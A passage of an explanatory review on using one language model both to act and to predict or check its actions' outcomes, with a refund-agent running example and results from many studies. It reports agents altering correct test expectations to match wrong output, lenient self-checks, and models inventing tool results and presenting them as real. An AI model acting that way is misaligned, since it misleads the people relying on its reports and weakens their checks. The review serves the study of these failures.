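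Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the action's author. The ratings changed when the action appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done. A larger reasoning budget before the rating didn't consistently reduce this effect.

The effect was strongest for actions that the model had generated itself. When the conversation presented another model's patch as the rater's own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the next-turn format. The wording of the prompt therefore can't fully explain the effect, and the model must be responding to something in its own output. In the tests of risky computer use, however, leniency also appeared for actions that the researchers had written in advance.

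A shop could therefore miss the problem if it tests its check on stored examples from other agents. It could measure an AUROC of 0.99, set its threshold accordingly, and then let through many more of its own agent's mistakes. The most convenient design is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, such as "Is this refund correct?" This takes little extra computation because the software can reuse the computation for the earlier conversation, but it puts the draft where the model judges it leniently. Presenting the call in a fresh conversation avoids this particular problem.

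The tests used short, simple conversations, so they don't show how strong the effect is after hours of work.

### Tests that repeat the error

An agent that can run its own tests doesn't have to rely on its opinion of its work, but it still has to decide what result a test should expect. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* using finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote code for 17 tasks, with five attempts in each of two agent programs. The models could run and revise their code before submitting it.

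Of the 1,020 attempts, 249 ended in a submission that failed the benchmark's hidden checks. In 71 of these (28.5%), the code and the agent's reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or error. In one case, Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misinterpreted a property of the material and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the code failed four of the five benchmark checks.

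The refund agent could make the same mistake even with a comparison that looks independent. If it writes 45 as both the refund amount and the expected amount, the program that compares them will find a match.

Agents sometimes abandoned a correct expectation. In another task on metal hardening, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents did some form of this in 12% of the failed submissions, changing the test or their interpretation of the result instead of the code.

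Weak tests were a more common problem than shared errors. Submissions could have several problems, and in 73% of the failed ones the agent had tested too few situations, while in 70% it had relied on checks too general to show that the numbers were right. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its code for three-dimensional structures only on a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape. A different tester who used only a perfect cube would have missed that error too.

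These percentages are approximate because language models assigned the labels. Three judge models disagreed about at least one label in 145 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model then decided. The sample also contains only failed submissions and leaves out every error that an agent found and fixed, so 28.5% is not the chance that an agent misses its own error.

In a separate part of the study, 15 models wrote tests without running any code. A test counted as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the programs, with 87.1% correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate on tests, at 82.6%. The two scores measure different things, but the change in ranking suggests that a model can be good at writing programs without being good at testing them. A model may therefore overlook its own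 mistakes partly because it is poor at finding mistakes in general.

### When the model writes the tool's response

The actor and predictor overlap most when the model's prediction replaces the tool's actual output. The text most likely to follow a tool call is a tool response, so if the software doesn't stop the model at the end of the call, the model may write the response itself and continue as if the tool had returned it. Any comparison of expected and actual results then compares two pieces of the model's own output.

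*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often 13 agents reported tool results without having run a tool. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. Agents did this in 0% to 42.5% of sessions, depending on the model. These are minimum figures, because the simple rules used to identify cases could miss some.

The main cause was the software around the model, which didn't make the model stop after a tool call. If the model's output contained both a call and a final answer, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The high figures therefore don't show how often current agents do this in a well-designed system.

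People can mistake invented tool results for real ones. Three people labelled 100 of the sessions, working from descriptions of the tasks rather than the real tool results. Their majority verdict differed from that of Gurram's checking program on 18 sessions. In eight of those, they had accepted a plausible result that the agent had described without running any tool.

Models can also invent results when their tools are unavailable. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that helps choose settings for metal 3D printing. In 725 test runs without access to the tools, the model's output never mentioned that it couldn't reach them. In 80.4% of runs it wrote a made-up tool call as ordinary text, and in 17.5% it also wrote a result and presented the invented values as real. In one run it gave a value of 1.41 for a measure of metal spatter, with a confidence interval.

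The prompt affected how the model presented the values it invented. With a neutral prompt, it still gave numbers, verdicts or settings in 90% of its answers to 505 requests for them, but attributed them to a model or database in only 5%.

A tool can also receive a valid call and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents sometimes responded by inventing a value, repeating a corrupted one, or reading missing data as zero. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. According to the paper, such a sentence works if it names something the model may do instead of answering.

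If the model invents a tool's response, the shop could tell a customer that a refund went through when the payment system never received a request. Asking the same model whether the refund succeeded does not protect against this, because the invented response is now part of its history. Ordinary software can prevent the problem by ending the model's turn after each tool call and inserting the tool's actual response.

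### Evidence that models can catch their own errors

A model can still recognize its own mistakes. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, a model rated its own patches in fresh conversations with an AUROC of 0.99. That figure may be unusually high, though. In the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, separate agents built on the same model reviewed finished work with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58. The two studies used different tasks and showed the reviewer different material, so it isn't clear which result is closer to ordinary use.

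Guo and colleagues tested a predictor that shared all its weights with the actor making the tool calls. It still caught roughly 73% of the wrong calls when the model wrote a single draft, but it had been trained for this task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise reports that even small models became much better at finding errors in their own solutions after practice in checking them.

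Comparisons between models can also exaggerate how much a model overlooks errors because they are its own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as authors with 15 as checkers and found that stronger models' errors are harder for any checker to detect. Weaker models more often leave obvious signs of error, such as contradicting themselves. If a strong model catches fewer of its own errors than of a weak model's, the reason may just be that its own are harder to detect.

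This complicates the evidence from advanced mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected wrong steps least often in its own solutions, which fits a blind spot for its own mistakes. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted errors more easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three. The regression in *Verification Mirage* is more convincing because it adjusts for how easily each model's errors go undetected.

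The checker's strength matters as well. In *PROVE* (2026), which also uses questions about medical images, checks by another model had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.726 when models checked themselves. But GPT-5.4, the best checker, was the only model that checked other models' answers. On its own answers it still scored 0.801, while the other models scored between 0.642 and 0.648 on theirs. Much of the gap between 0.821 and 0.726 is therefore probably due to GPT-5.4's ability, not to models being worse at checking their own work. Every model did worst on its own answers, though, so self-checking still seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

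Jin and colleagues also made the same weights more useful as a checker with a method called MirageCheck. The model first answers the question again without seeing its original answer. It then turns any disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a mark is on the left or the right. It answers that question in a new conversation, without seeing either answer, and the original answer stands only if this observation supports it.

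This reduced the share of wrong answers the models accepted from more than 70% to 39.5%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was still only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a smaller experiment, extra information helped models judge a claim only when it was relevant to that claim, which may explain why narrow questions help. Five models judged claims about whether a region was left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when the prompt included the region's position on the irrelevant axis, and 57% when it included the position on the relevant axis.

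For the refund of 12000, the shop could ask the model which items the customer reported broken, without showing it the draft. Software could then compare the price of those items with the refund amount. For the refund of 45, the check depends on the unit of the amount. The model may say euros again if it answers from memory, so the check has to take the unit from the payment system's documentation.

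## Does training to predict outcomes improve action?

Using the same weights to act and to predict outcomes makes it harder for a model to detect its own mistakes, but it could also help the model make fewer. To predict what the payment system will do with a refund of 45, a network has to represent that amounts are in cents. If the same network writes the refund calls, it may use that fact when it chooses the amount. Both the call and the prediction depend on the network's internal state, so training that improves the predictions also changes the state from which the model acts.

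Data for training a model to predict outcomes is easy to collect because every action produces an observation that shows whether the prediction was right. Nobody has to label an action, such as a refund, as correct or wrong. DyMo's tool calls improved when its training included predictions, but such a gain can have several causes.

### A reward for accurate predictions

In February 2026, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, introduced a method (RWML) that trains an agent on predictions alone. The agent first works through practice tasks while software records each history, action and resulting observation. The training program then shows the model a history and an action, and the model reasons in writing before it predicts the next observation. The reward depends on the embedding similarity of the predicted and real observations, which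 measures how close they are in meaning:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \text{sim}(\hat{o}_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) < \tau_d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On ALFWorld, $\tau_d$ was 0.2, so a prediction earned the reward if its similarity was above 0.8.

The model learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. With eight predictions for one action, each gets the advantage

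$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight earn the reward, they get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Embeddings can miss a wrong field in a structured tool response, so Yu and colleagues measured word overlap instead for these responses on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They also replaced each value with its data type to stop the model from memorising customers' details. In our refund case, 12000 and 4500 would both become "a number", so the model would learn what a receipt contains but not which amount to expect.

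The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. The model was Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward only for correct format | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then reward for task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML more than doubled success on ALFWorld, although it never rewarded the model for choosing a good action. Using it before task-success training also worked better than task-success training alone. Agents that had both received more training in total, which could explain part of the difference. But when Yu and colleagues replaced RWML with supervised training on the same observations, the combination scored only 80.4% and 40.3%, so extra training is not enough by itself. Without task-success training, the supervised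 model completed 2.8% of ALFWorld tasks. It had learned to write observations without reasoning first, and its training had changed many more of its weights.

The predictions also became much more accurate. Human judges who didn't know which model wrote each prediction accepted 67% of them on ALFWorld after RWML, up from 11%, and 61% on τ²-bench, up from 13%. The share of invalid tool calls on τ²-bench, such as calls to tools that don't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

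A model could make fewer invalid calls just because it has learned to format its output. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a model on the same data but rewarding only correct formatting. This model hardly improved, and they concluded that RWML's gains come from learning about the environment.

### Predicting a score before the test

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, also trained one model to act and predict, this time at once. Their main task was to design molecules with five desired properties. The model sees three earlier molecules and writes a new one, along with a prediction of its properties and overall score. An evaluator program then returns the real values, and the model compares them with its prediction before it proposes another molecule. The reward for each molecule is

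$$r = 0.8\,s + 0.2\,(1 - D),$$

where $s$ is the real overall score and $D$ is the size of the prediction error. A whole attempt earns the highest $r$ of any molecule in it.

The table compares versions built on Qwen3-8B. Each could evaluate 3,000 molecules, and the scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Version | Score of best molecule |
|---|---|
| One proposal at a time | 4.088 ± 0.201 |
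| One proposal at a time, with prediction | 4.150 ± 0.231 |
| Several rounds with tools | 4.071 ± 0.106 |
| Several rounds with tools and prediction | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning (full WMLLM) | 4.385 ± 0.130 |

The full system beat all six established methods in the comparison, the best of which scored 4.214. But most of its advantage appeared before any training. Asking an untrained agent for predictions raised its score by 0.258, and reinforcement learning added only 0.056, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The prompt has the model write each molecule before the prediction, so the prediction can improve only later molecules, perhaps because the model has to explain to itself why its estimate was wrong.

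Li and colleagues also compared WMLLM with a version that made no predictions. WMLLM scored higher on three mathematical construction problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square, and completed 43.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 30.0% for the other version. That version lacked both the prediction step and the reward for accurate predictions, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of making predictions from the effect of learning to make them well.

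### Training on the wrong observations

The two methods leave open whether the model has to learn anything true about its environment. In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues, in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B to predict observations with the RWML reward and then corrupting the reward. They compared four conditions:

- The untrained model showed how well the agent did to begin with.
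- One model trained on the true next observation for each action.
- A second model trained on mismatched observations. Each was a real observation from the same environment but belonged to a different action, so after opening a microwave the target might describe a shelf.
- A third model received rewards from coin flips. Each prediction earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained.

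The three trained models had the same prompts, settings and number of training steps. Che and colleagues had all four models act in ALFWorld, with 64 attempts at each task and a list of available actions at every step. A judge model separately checked each model's predictions for 1,200 new actions, ignoring details nobody could have known in advance.

| Training | Predictions correct | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Steps spent in loops |
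|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 24.69% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 3.26% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 2.13% |
| Coin flips | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 1.92% |

The model trained on mismatched observations was much worse at prediction than the untrained model, but it completed three times as many tasks in a single attempt. This training produced 89% of the gain from training on true observations. Rewarding the model by coin flip, which gave it no information about the environment, still produced 73% of that gain.

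Training on correct observations helped most clearly in single attempts. When one success in 64 attempts was enough to count a task as solved, the coin-flip model did slightly better than the model trained on true observations. By that measure, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a task 96% of the time. For an agent handling refunds, success on the first attempt matters much more than success within 64.

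Che and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different training method, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has already seen the next observation. The trained model succeeded in one attempt 29.3% of the time when the copy had seen true observations and 26.7% when it had seen mismatched ones.

### When the agent writes its own actions

An agent that has to write its own actions should benefit more from knowledge of the environment than one that picks from a list. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the ALFWorld test with a prompt that described the types of action but didn't list the available actions.

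| Training | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Steps with no action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.09% | 98.38% |
| True observations | 8.95% | 52.92% | 65.32% |
| Mismatched observations | 14.52% | 70.80% | 49.61% |
| Coin flips | 14.34% | 74.09% | 55.73% |

The model trained on true observations was still the best predictor, but it fell from first to last among the three trained models in single attempts. It also solved the fewest tasks within 64 attempts. It more often wrote actions that the environment couldn't carry out, so learning to predict the results of actions evidently didn't teach it to write valid ones.

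The results on ScienceWorld, which also gave no list, are less informative. The model trained on true observations predicted 72% of results correctly, compared with 10% for the one trained on mismatched observations, but both completed fewer than 2% of tasks in one attempt. Within 64 attempts, the coin-flip model solved 16.0% of tasks and the model trained on true observations solved 11.5%.

The refund agent falls somewhere between the two ALFWorld tests. It has a list of tools but must write the amount itself, so the test without listed actions may be the better guide to mistakes such as writing 12000.

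### Fewer loops and failed actions

Training changed how the models used their steps, whether or not the observations were correct. When actions were listed, the untrained model carried out no action in 63% of its steps, compared with between 14% and 20% for the trained models. The trained models also rarely repeated the same cycle of actions. ALFWorld ended each attempt after 30 steps, so wasting fewer steps left many more for the task.

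With GRPO training, the models also compared alternative actions more often in their reasoning, in 9.7% to 12.7% of steps, up from 7.7%. In one session, the model trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple. It wrongly predicted that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, and considered the stove. It then tried the microwave anyway, which worked, and finished the task.

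A change of a few points in how often models compare actions seems too small to explain a threefold rise in success. The judge model also labeled only 300 steps per condition. Che and colleagues checked 60 steps where the judge had found that a model revised its choice, and they agreed with the judge on 40. The drop in wasted steps more likely explains most of the gain.

Another test compared the models at 710 fixed points in recorded sessions. The model trained on true observations favoured the true next observation over a mismatched one more strongly than the model trained on mismatched observations did. The difference averaged 9.19 in log-probability, a factor of nearly 10,000. Although the two models had learned very different things about the environment, they mostly chose similar actions after reasoning.

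### Why coin flips can help

If a reward doesn't depend on the response, it shouldn't favour good responses over bad ones. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the expected push on the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0.$$

The updates from one set of weights therefore average to zero, but a single training run can still change the model substantially.

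Researchers had already seen random rewards improve models on mathematics problems, but they disagree about why. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe two main explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. One is that the test problems were in the models' earlier training data. The other is that the improvement comes from details of reinforcement learning such as clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model and may favour responses that are already likely. Clipping probably can't explain the ALFWorld results, because Che and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, which leaves almost nothing to clip.

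Mao and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and the prompt. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from a slightly later stage of its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, compared with 2.9 points for the earlier version. When they replaced each mathematics question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen abilities that a model already has, provided the prompt brings them out. The coin-flip model on ALFWorld also trained on prompts that described household tasks and asked it to reason about the effects of actions.

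If rewards that ignore the content of a prediction can work, a reward for correct format should work too, but Yu and colleagues found that it barely helped. GRPO's formula may explain why. Once a model writes all its predictions in the correct format, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from the reward. A model rewarded by coin flips keeps changing, because eight flips come out the same less than 1% of the time. The format test may therefore have removed most of the training as well as the information about the environment. Neither team has tested this explanation.

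### How much correct observations add

The difference between true and mismatched observations was 2.75 points in single attempts with listed actions. That may understate the value of accurate rewards, because a model can still earn the mismatched reward by writing a typical observation, which may teach it the names and phrases that the environment uses.

Che and colleagues removed this effect by scoring each group of eight predictions as usual and then shuffling the scores within the group. The success rate on a single attempt fell from 37.3% to 28.4% for the model trained on true observations, and from 34.6% to 31.7% for the one trained on mismatched observations. Rewarding the predictions that matched their target therefore helped, even when the target was wrong. Shuffling also raised the second model's prediction accuracy from 27% to 50%, even though its success rate fell.

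Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reached a similar result with a different method. Wang trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld with a reward for task success and, in some runs, also trained it to write the next observation. In one set of runs, the model completed 68.6% of tasks when trained to write true observations and an average of 78.8% when trained to write placebos, such as shuffled observations or random words. In a second set, the figures were 57.9% and 67.9%. Wang concludes that the extra training stabilises the model regardless of what the text contains. Rewarding predictions directly could be harmful. When Wang rewarded ALFWorld agents at each step for improving their predictions, using GRPO's usual normalisation, they ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks.

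Some evidence supports the original idea. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube study in which training a network to predict the cube's true state made its internal representation of the cube more accurate. The more accurate the representation, the more the network gained from later reinforcement learning. A cube has fixed rules and no hidden parts, so accurate prediction may be more useful there than in a household with closed drawers.

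Che and colleagues also used coin flips as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter, screenshot-reading model on web tasks. The share of tasks it solved within 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, or about 10 more of the 201 tasks. They didn't train a version on true observations for comparison, so the result is evidence that random rewards can help, but it doesn't show whether correct rewards would help more.

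Their main comparisons all use one 7B model in two text worlds, with two closely related ways of learning from the next observation. The reported uncertainty covers the choice of tasks but not the variation between training runs, which Mao and colleagues found to be large with random rewards. A second run could change a three-point gap, or even the order of the models. A larger model that already avoids loops and invalid actions would gain less from such side effects, so correct observations might account for more of its improvement, or it might improve little.

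The shop could run the same comparison on its own refund records by training one copy of its agent on real responses and another on shuffled ones. It should measure predictions and refunds separately, because an agent can issue better refunds after this training and still be a poor choice for predicting the results of its actions, as the model trained on mismatched observations was on ALFWorld.

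## What goes wrong when one network is trained for both jobs?

Acting and predicting don't always improve together, and training one network for both can do harm. A model that learned to predict people's actions may predict its own incorrectly. Training for one job can make the network worse at the other. If a model's reward depends on its own verdicts, it can increase that reward by approving more often.

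### Reading its own action as evidence

A language model is first trained to predict text that others wrote. Software can then use it to act by having it predict what a competent person would do next and carrying out the prediction. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* why this can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

People often act on facts that the records of their work leave out. A model trained on those records learns to infer the missing facts from what the person did, which is correct as long as a person is acting. When the model acts, it chooses without knowing the facts, so its choice is not evidence about them. If it still infers the facts from its own choice, it makes the error that Ortega and colleagues call an auto-suggestive delusion.

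Suppose the shop trains a model on records of its human staff's work. The staff looked at customers' photos to see what had arrived broken, but the records don't include the photos. In 80% of orders like ours, only the lamp was broken, and the staff correctly refunded 4500. In the other 20%, all three items were broken, and they correctly refunded 12000.

The trained model has no access to the photos, so it writes 4500 in 80% of cases and 12000 in 20%. Suppose it writes 12000 for our customer. In the records, staff refunded that amount only when everything had arrived broken, so the model now predicts with certainty that the refund is right. The real chance is 20%. Over many orders, its refunds would be right 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but it would predict 100%. A check based on these predictions would approve any amount that staff had refunded in the records.

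In symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. Someone else's action is evidence about $\theta$, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

For an action that the model chose itself, written $\text{do}(a)$, the belief about $\theta$ should stay where it was, and the forecast should average over the possibilities:

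$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta), \qquad P(o \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta).$$

This gives the correct forecasts of 80% for a refund of 4500 and 20% for a refund of 12000. The model can still learn about $\theta$ from what happens next, such as the customer's reply.

The problem disappears if the history contains the hidden fact, because the action adds no information about it. A refund agent that can read the complaint is therefore safer than one that has to guess. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem in ordinary text, in which a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell" and then treats the name in its own output as evidence that Maxwell wrote it.

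### Planning for a weaker player

Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its next action as if a less competent agent will choose the later ones. They illustrate it with a card game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Picking three diamonds always wins, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

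Now train a model on players who choose at random, and ask it what a winning player would do first. Only a quarter of the random players who open with a diamond go on to win, compared with half of those who open with a heart. So

$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13,$$

and the model opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it did open with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win every time, because no other continuation wins. The model has learned correctly that players who open with a diamond usually lose. It applies this to itself, although it would play the later rounds much better than they did.

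A refund agent could learn the same habit. If most staff who began a careful three-step check gave up halfway and got the refund wrong, a model trained on their records might avoid the check, even though the model would have completed every step.

### Why training on its own output helps

A bigger model or more records of the same kind wouldn't solve either problem, because the model already predicts those records correctly. Data about the model's own actions helps. Once the shop adds the model's refunds and their real results to the training data, the data includes refunds of 12000 to customers with one broken lamp, and a model trained on it learns that such a refund is right only 20% of the time. The model doesn't need access to the photos, but the data does have to show which refunds were wrong.

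In the card game, the remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins and train on those. Each round changes the policy $\pi_k$ according to

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\; P_{\pi_k}(\text{win} \mid s, a).$$

Applying this rule to the card game gives the following figures.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 50% | 38% |
| Model asked for winning moves | 33% | 67% |
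| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

The model's opening is at first worse than the random players' opening, because it reflects how they played the later rounds. After that, the odds of a diamond double in every round. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on the best policy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, if the first model gives every action some chance. The proof assumes that the model learns each new set of games perfectly.

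They also tested retraining on small networks. In one game, the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The first ten positions of the code never change, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data always know the code, so the model predicts that the lock will open as soon as it has set the last switches. Retraining the model on its own games reduced the gap between the predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18, measured as a divergence that is zero when the two agree, but the share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

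In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second, with a draw counted as half a win. Measured incoherence rose slightly when the model went first and fell slightly when it went second. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory guarantees coherence only in the limit.

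None of these experiments used a language model. Current agents usually get some reinforcement learning on their own actions, which should reduce both problems. DyMo's reinforcement stage and RWML also train the predictor on the results of the model's own actions. The shop's risk would be greatest if it trained a predictor only on the records of competent staff.

### Losing one skill while learning the other

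*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) compares several orders of training for the same network. The network was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ALFWorld's household tasks. It learned prediction through either supervised training, which teaches it to write the exact next observation, or RWML, which rewards a prediction close enough in meaning to the real one. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

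| Training | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| Supervised prediction | 5.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Rewarded prediction | 33.6 | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| Task success | 84.6 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| Supervised prediction, then task success | 66.4 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
| Rewarded prediction, then task success | 87.0 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

Supervised training on prediction almost destroyed the model's ability to act, and later training on task success didn't fully restore it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned surface patterns of the text rather than how the environment works. Whether the damage lasts seems to depend on details of the training, because Yu and colleagues had reached 80.4% with a similar combination. The damage was also milder on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, where supervised training on prediction lowered Qwen3-8B's success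 rate from 33.7% to 26.0%. Training on task success then raised it to 38.3%, about the same as training on task success alone (39.3%).

Task training can also weaken a model's ability to predict observations. Xu and colleagues gave each ALFWorld model 512 new actions and measured the entropy of its predictions at each token of the real next observation. Lower entropy means the model spreads its probability over fewer tokens. Training with rewards for prediction lowered the entropy. Task training from the base model raised it above the starting level, but a model trained on prediction first kept most of that reduction through task training.

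Entropy in this sense measures confidence, and a model can be confident but wrong. The models were also told to answer the test without reasoning, whereas the RWML reward had trained them to reason before predicting. The test is therefore indirect evidence of how accurate an agent's forecasts would be in use.

The 84.4% result also depends on the settings. Xu and colleagues tried five other versions of rewarded prediction: a stricter threshold, a looser threshold, expert sessions as data, several steps predicted at once, and a judge model in place of the similarity score. After task training, the best of these reached 78.7%, about the same as the 78.3% from task training alone. The other four did worse, with the lowest at 71.9%. The reported spread covers repeated evaluations of each model, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

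### Shared inputs, separate outputs

To see how the two kinds of training interact, Xu and colleagues examined how each one changed the network's weights. Training changes a weight matrix by some amount $\Delta$, which can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i.$$

Here $x$ is the input to that layer. Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the changed layer detects, $u_i$ is what the layer adds to its output when the pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of that addition. In the refund case, both jobs might rely on a pattern that means "this amount is in cents". Prediction training could connect that pattern to the text of the receipt, and task training could connect it to the number the model writes in the call.

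Xu and colleagues studied a model that had learned prediction before task training. They compared the change from task training with the 500 strongest input patterns, and then the 500 strongest output directions, of the change from prediction training. They removed parts of the task-training change and measured success again. Success averaged 84.4% for the full model and 32.7% with all of the task-training change removed.

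| Part of the task-training change that they kept | Compared by input pattern | Compared by output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Only what matches prediction training | 81.6% | 58.6% |
| Everything except what matches | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| A random part of the same size | 41.1% | 49.9% |

The part of the task-training change that reads the same inputs as the prediction-training change was enough for nearly full performance. Removing the part that writes to the same outputs did no harm. The two changes therefore appear to read much the same information but write mostly to different outputs.

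Removing the shared inputs did little harm either, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned other ways to get the same information. A model trained on task success directly from the base model lacked these alternatives, and its success rate fell from 78.3% to 66.0% when it lost those inputs.

The overlap in inputs is the more surprising half of this finding, because two unrelated directions in layers with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The paper also gives overlap scores of 0.04 for the leading output direction and 0.63 for the leading input pattern, but these compare task training with and without earlier prediction training. The evidence about prediction and task training comes from the removal tests. On τ²-bench, most differences in those tests were a few points, similar to the variation between evaluations.

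Task training can make next-observation prediction worse even when it writes mostly to directions other than the predictor's. This happened when task training started from the base model. Later layers combine what earlier layers write, so a change in one direction can alter how the network uses another.

### Attempts to keep both skills

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues tried merging, which combines two trained models without further training. One method, TIES, takes the change that each kind of training made to the weights and keeps the largest 40% of the entries. Where the two changes to a weight have opposite signs, it picks one sign, and it then averages the entries that remain. A second method, KnOTS, first rewrites both changes in terms of common directions, normally output directions. Because the two kinds of training seemed to share inputs, Xu and colleagues also built a version that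 uses common input patterns.

The other remedy works during task training. At each step, the program takes 32 of the transitions that the agent has just experienced and adds a supervised prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

This requires no extra actions in the environment. The table gives average success on ALFWorld. The first column shows results when starting from the model trained only on task success, and the second when starting from the model that learned prediction first.

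| Remedy | Task training only | Prediction, then task training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| TIES merging | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| KnOTS, common outputs | 81.2% | 86.3% |
| KnOTS, common inputs | 83.2% | 85.9% |
| Prediction loss during task training | not tested | 85.0% |

Merging with common inputs recovered most of the benefit of training in sequence, consistent with the finding about shared inputs. The prediction loss raised success on familiar tasks from 87.0% to 90.4% but lowered it on unseen tasks from 81.8% to 79.5%. A small amount of supervised prediction alongside task training did little harm, although training on supervised prediction alone had ruined the actor.

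Merging worked less well on τ²-bench, where merging the prediction model into the sequentially trained one lowered its success rate from 45.0% to 39.3% at best. Xu and colleagues judged all these remedies by task success and didn't report whether the resulting models predicted better, so the results don't show whether a merged model would make a better check.

### Rewards from the model's own verdicts

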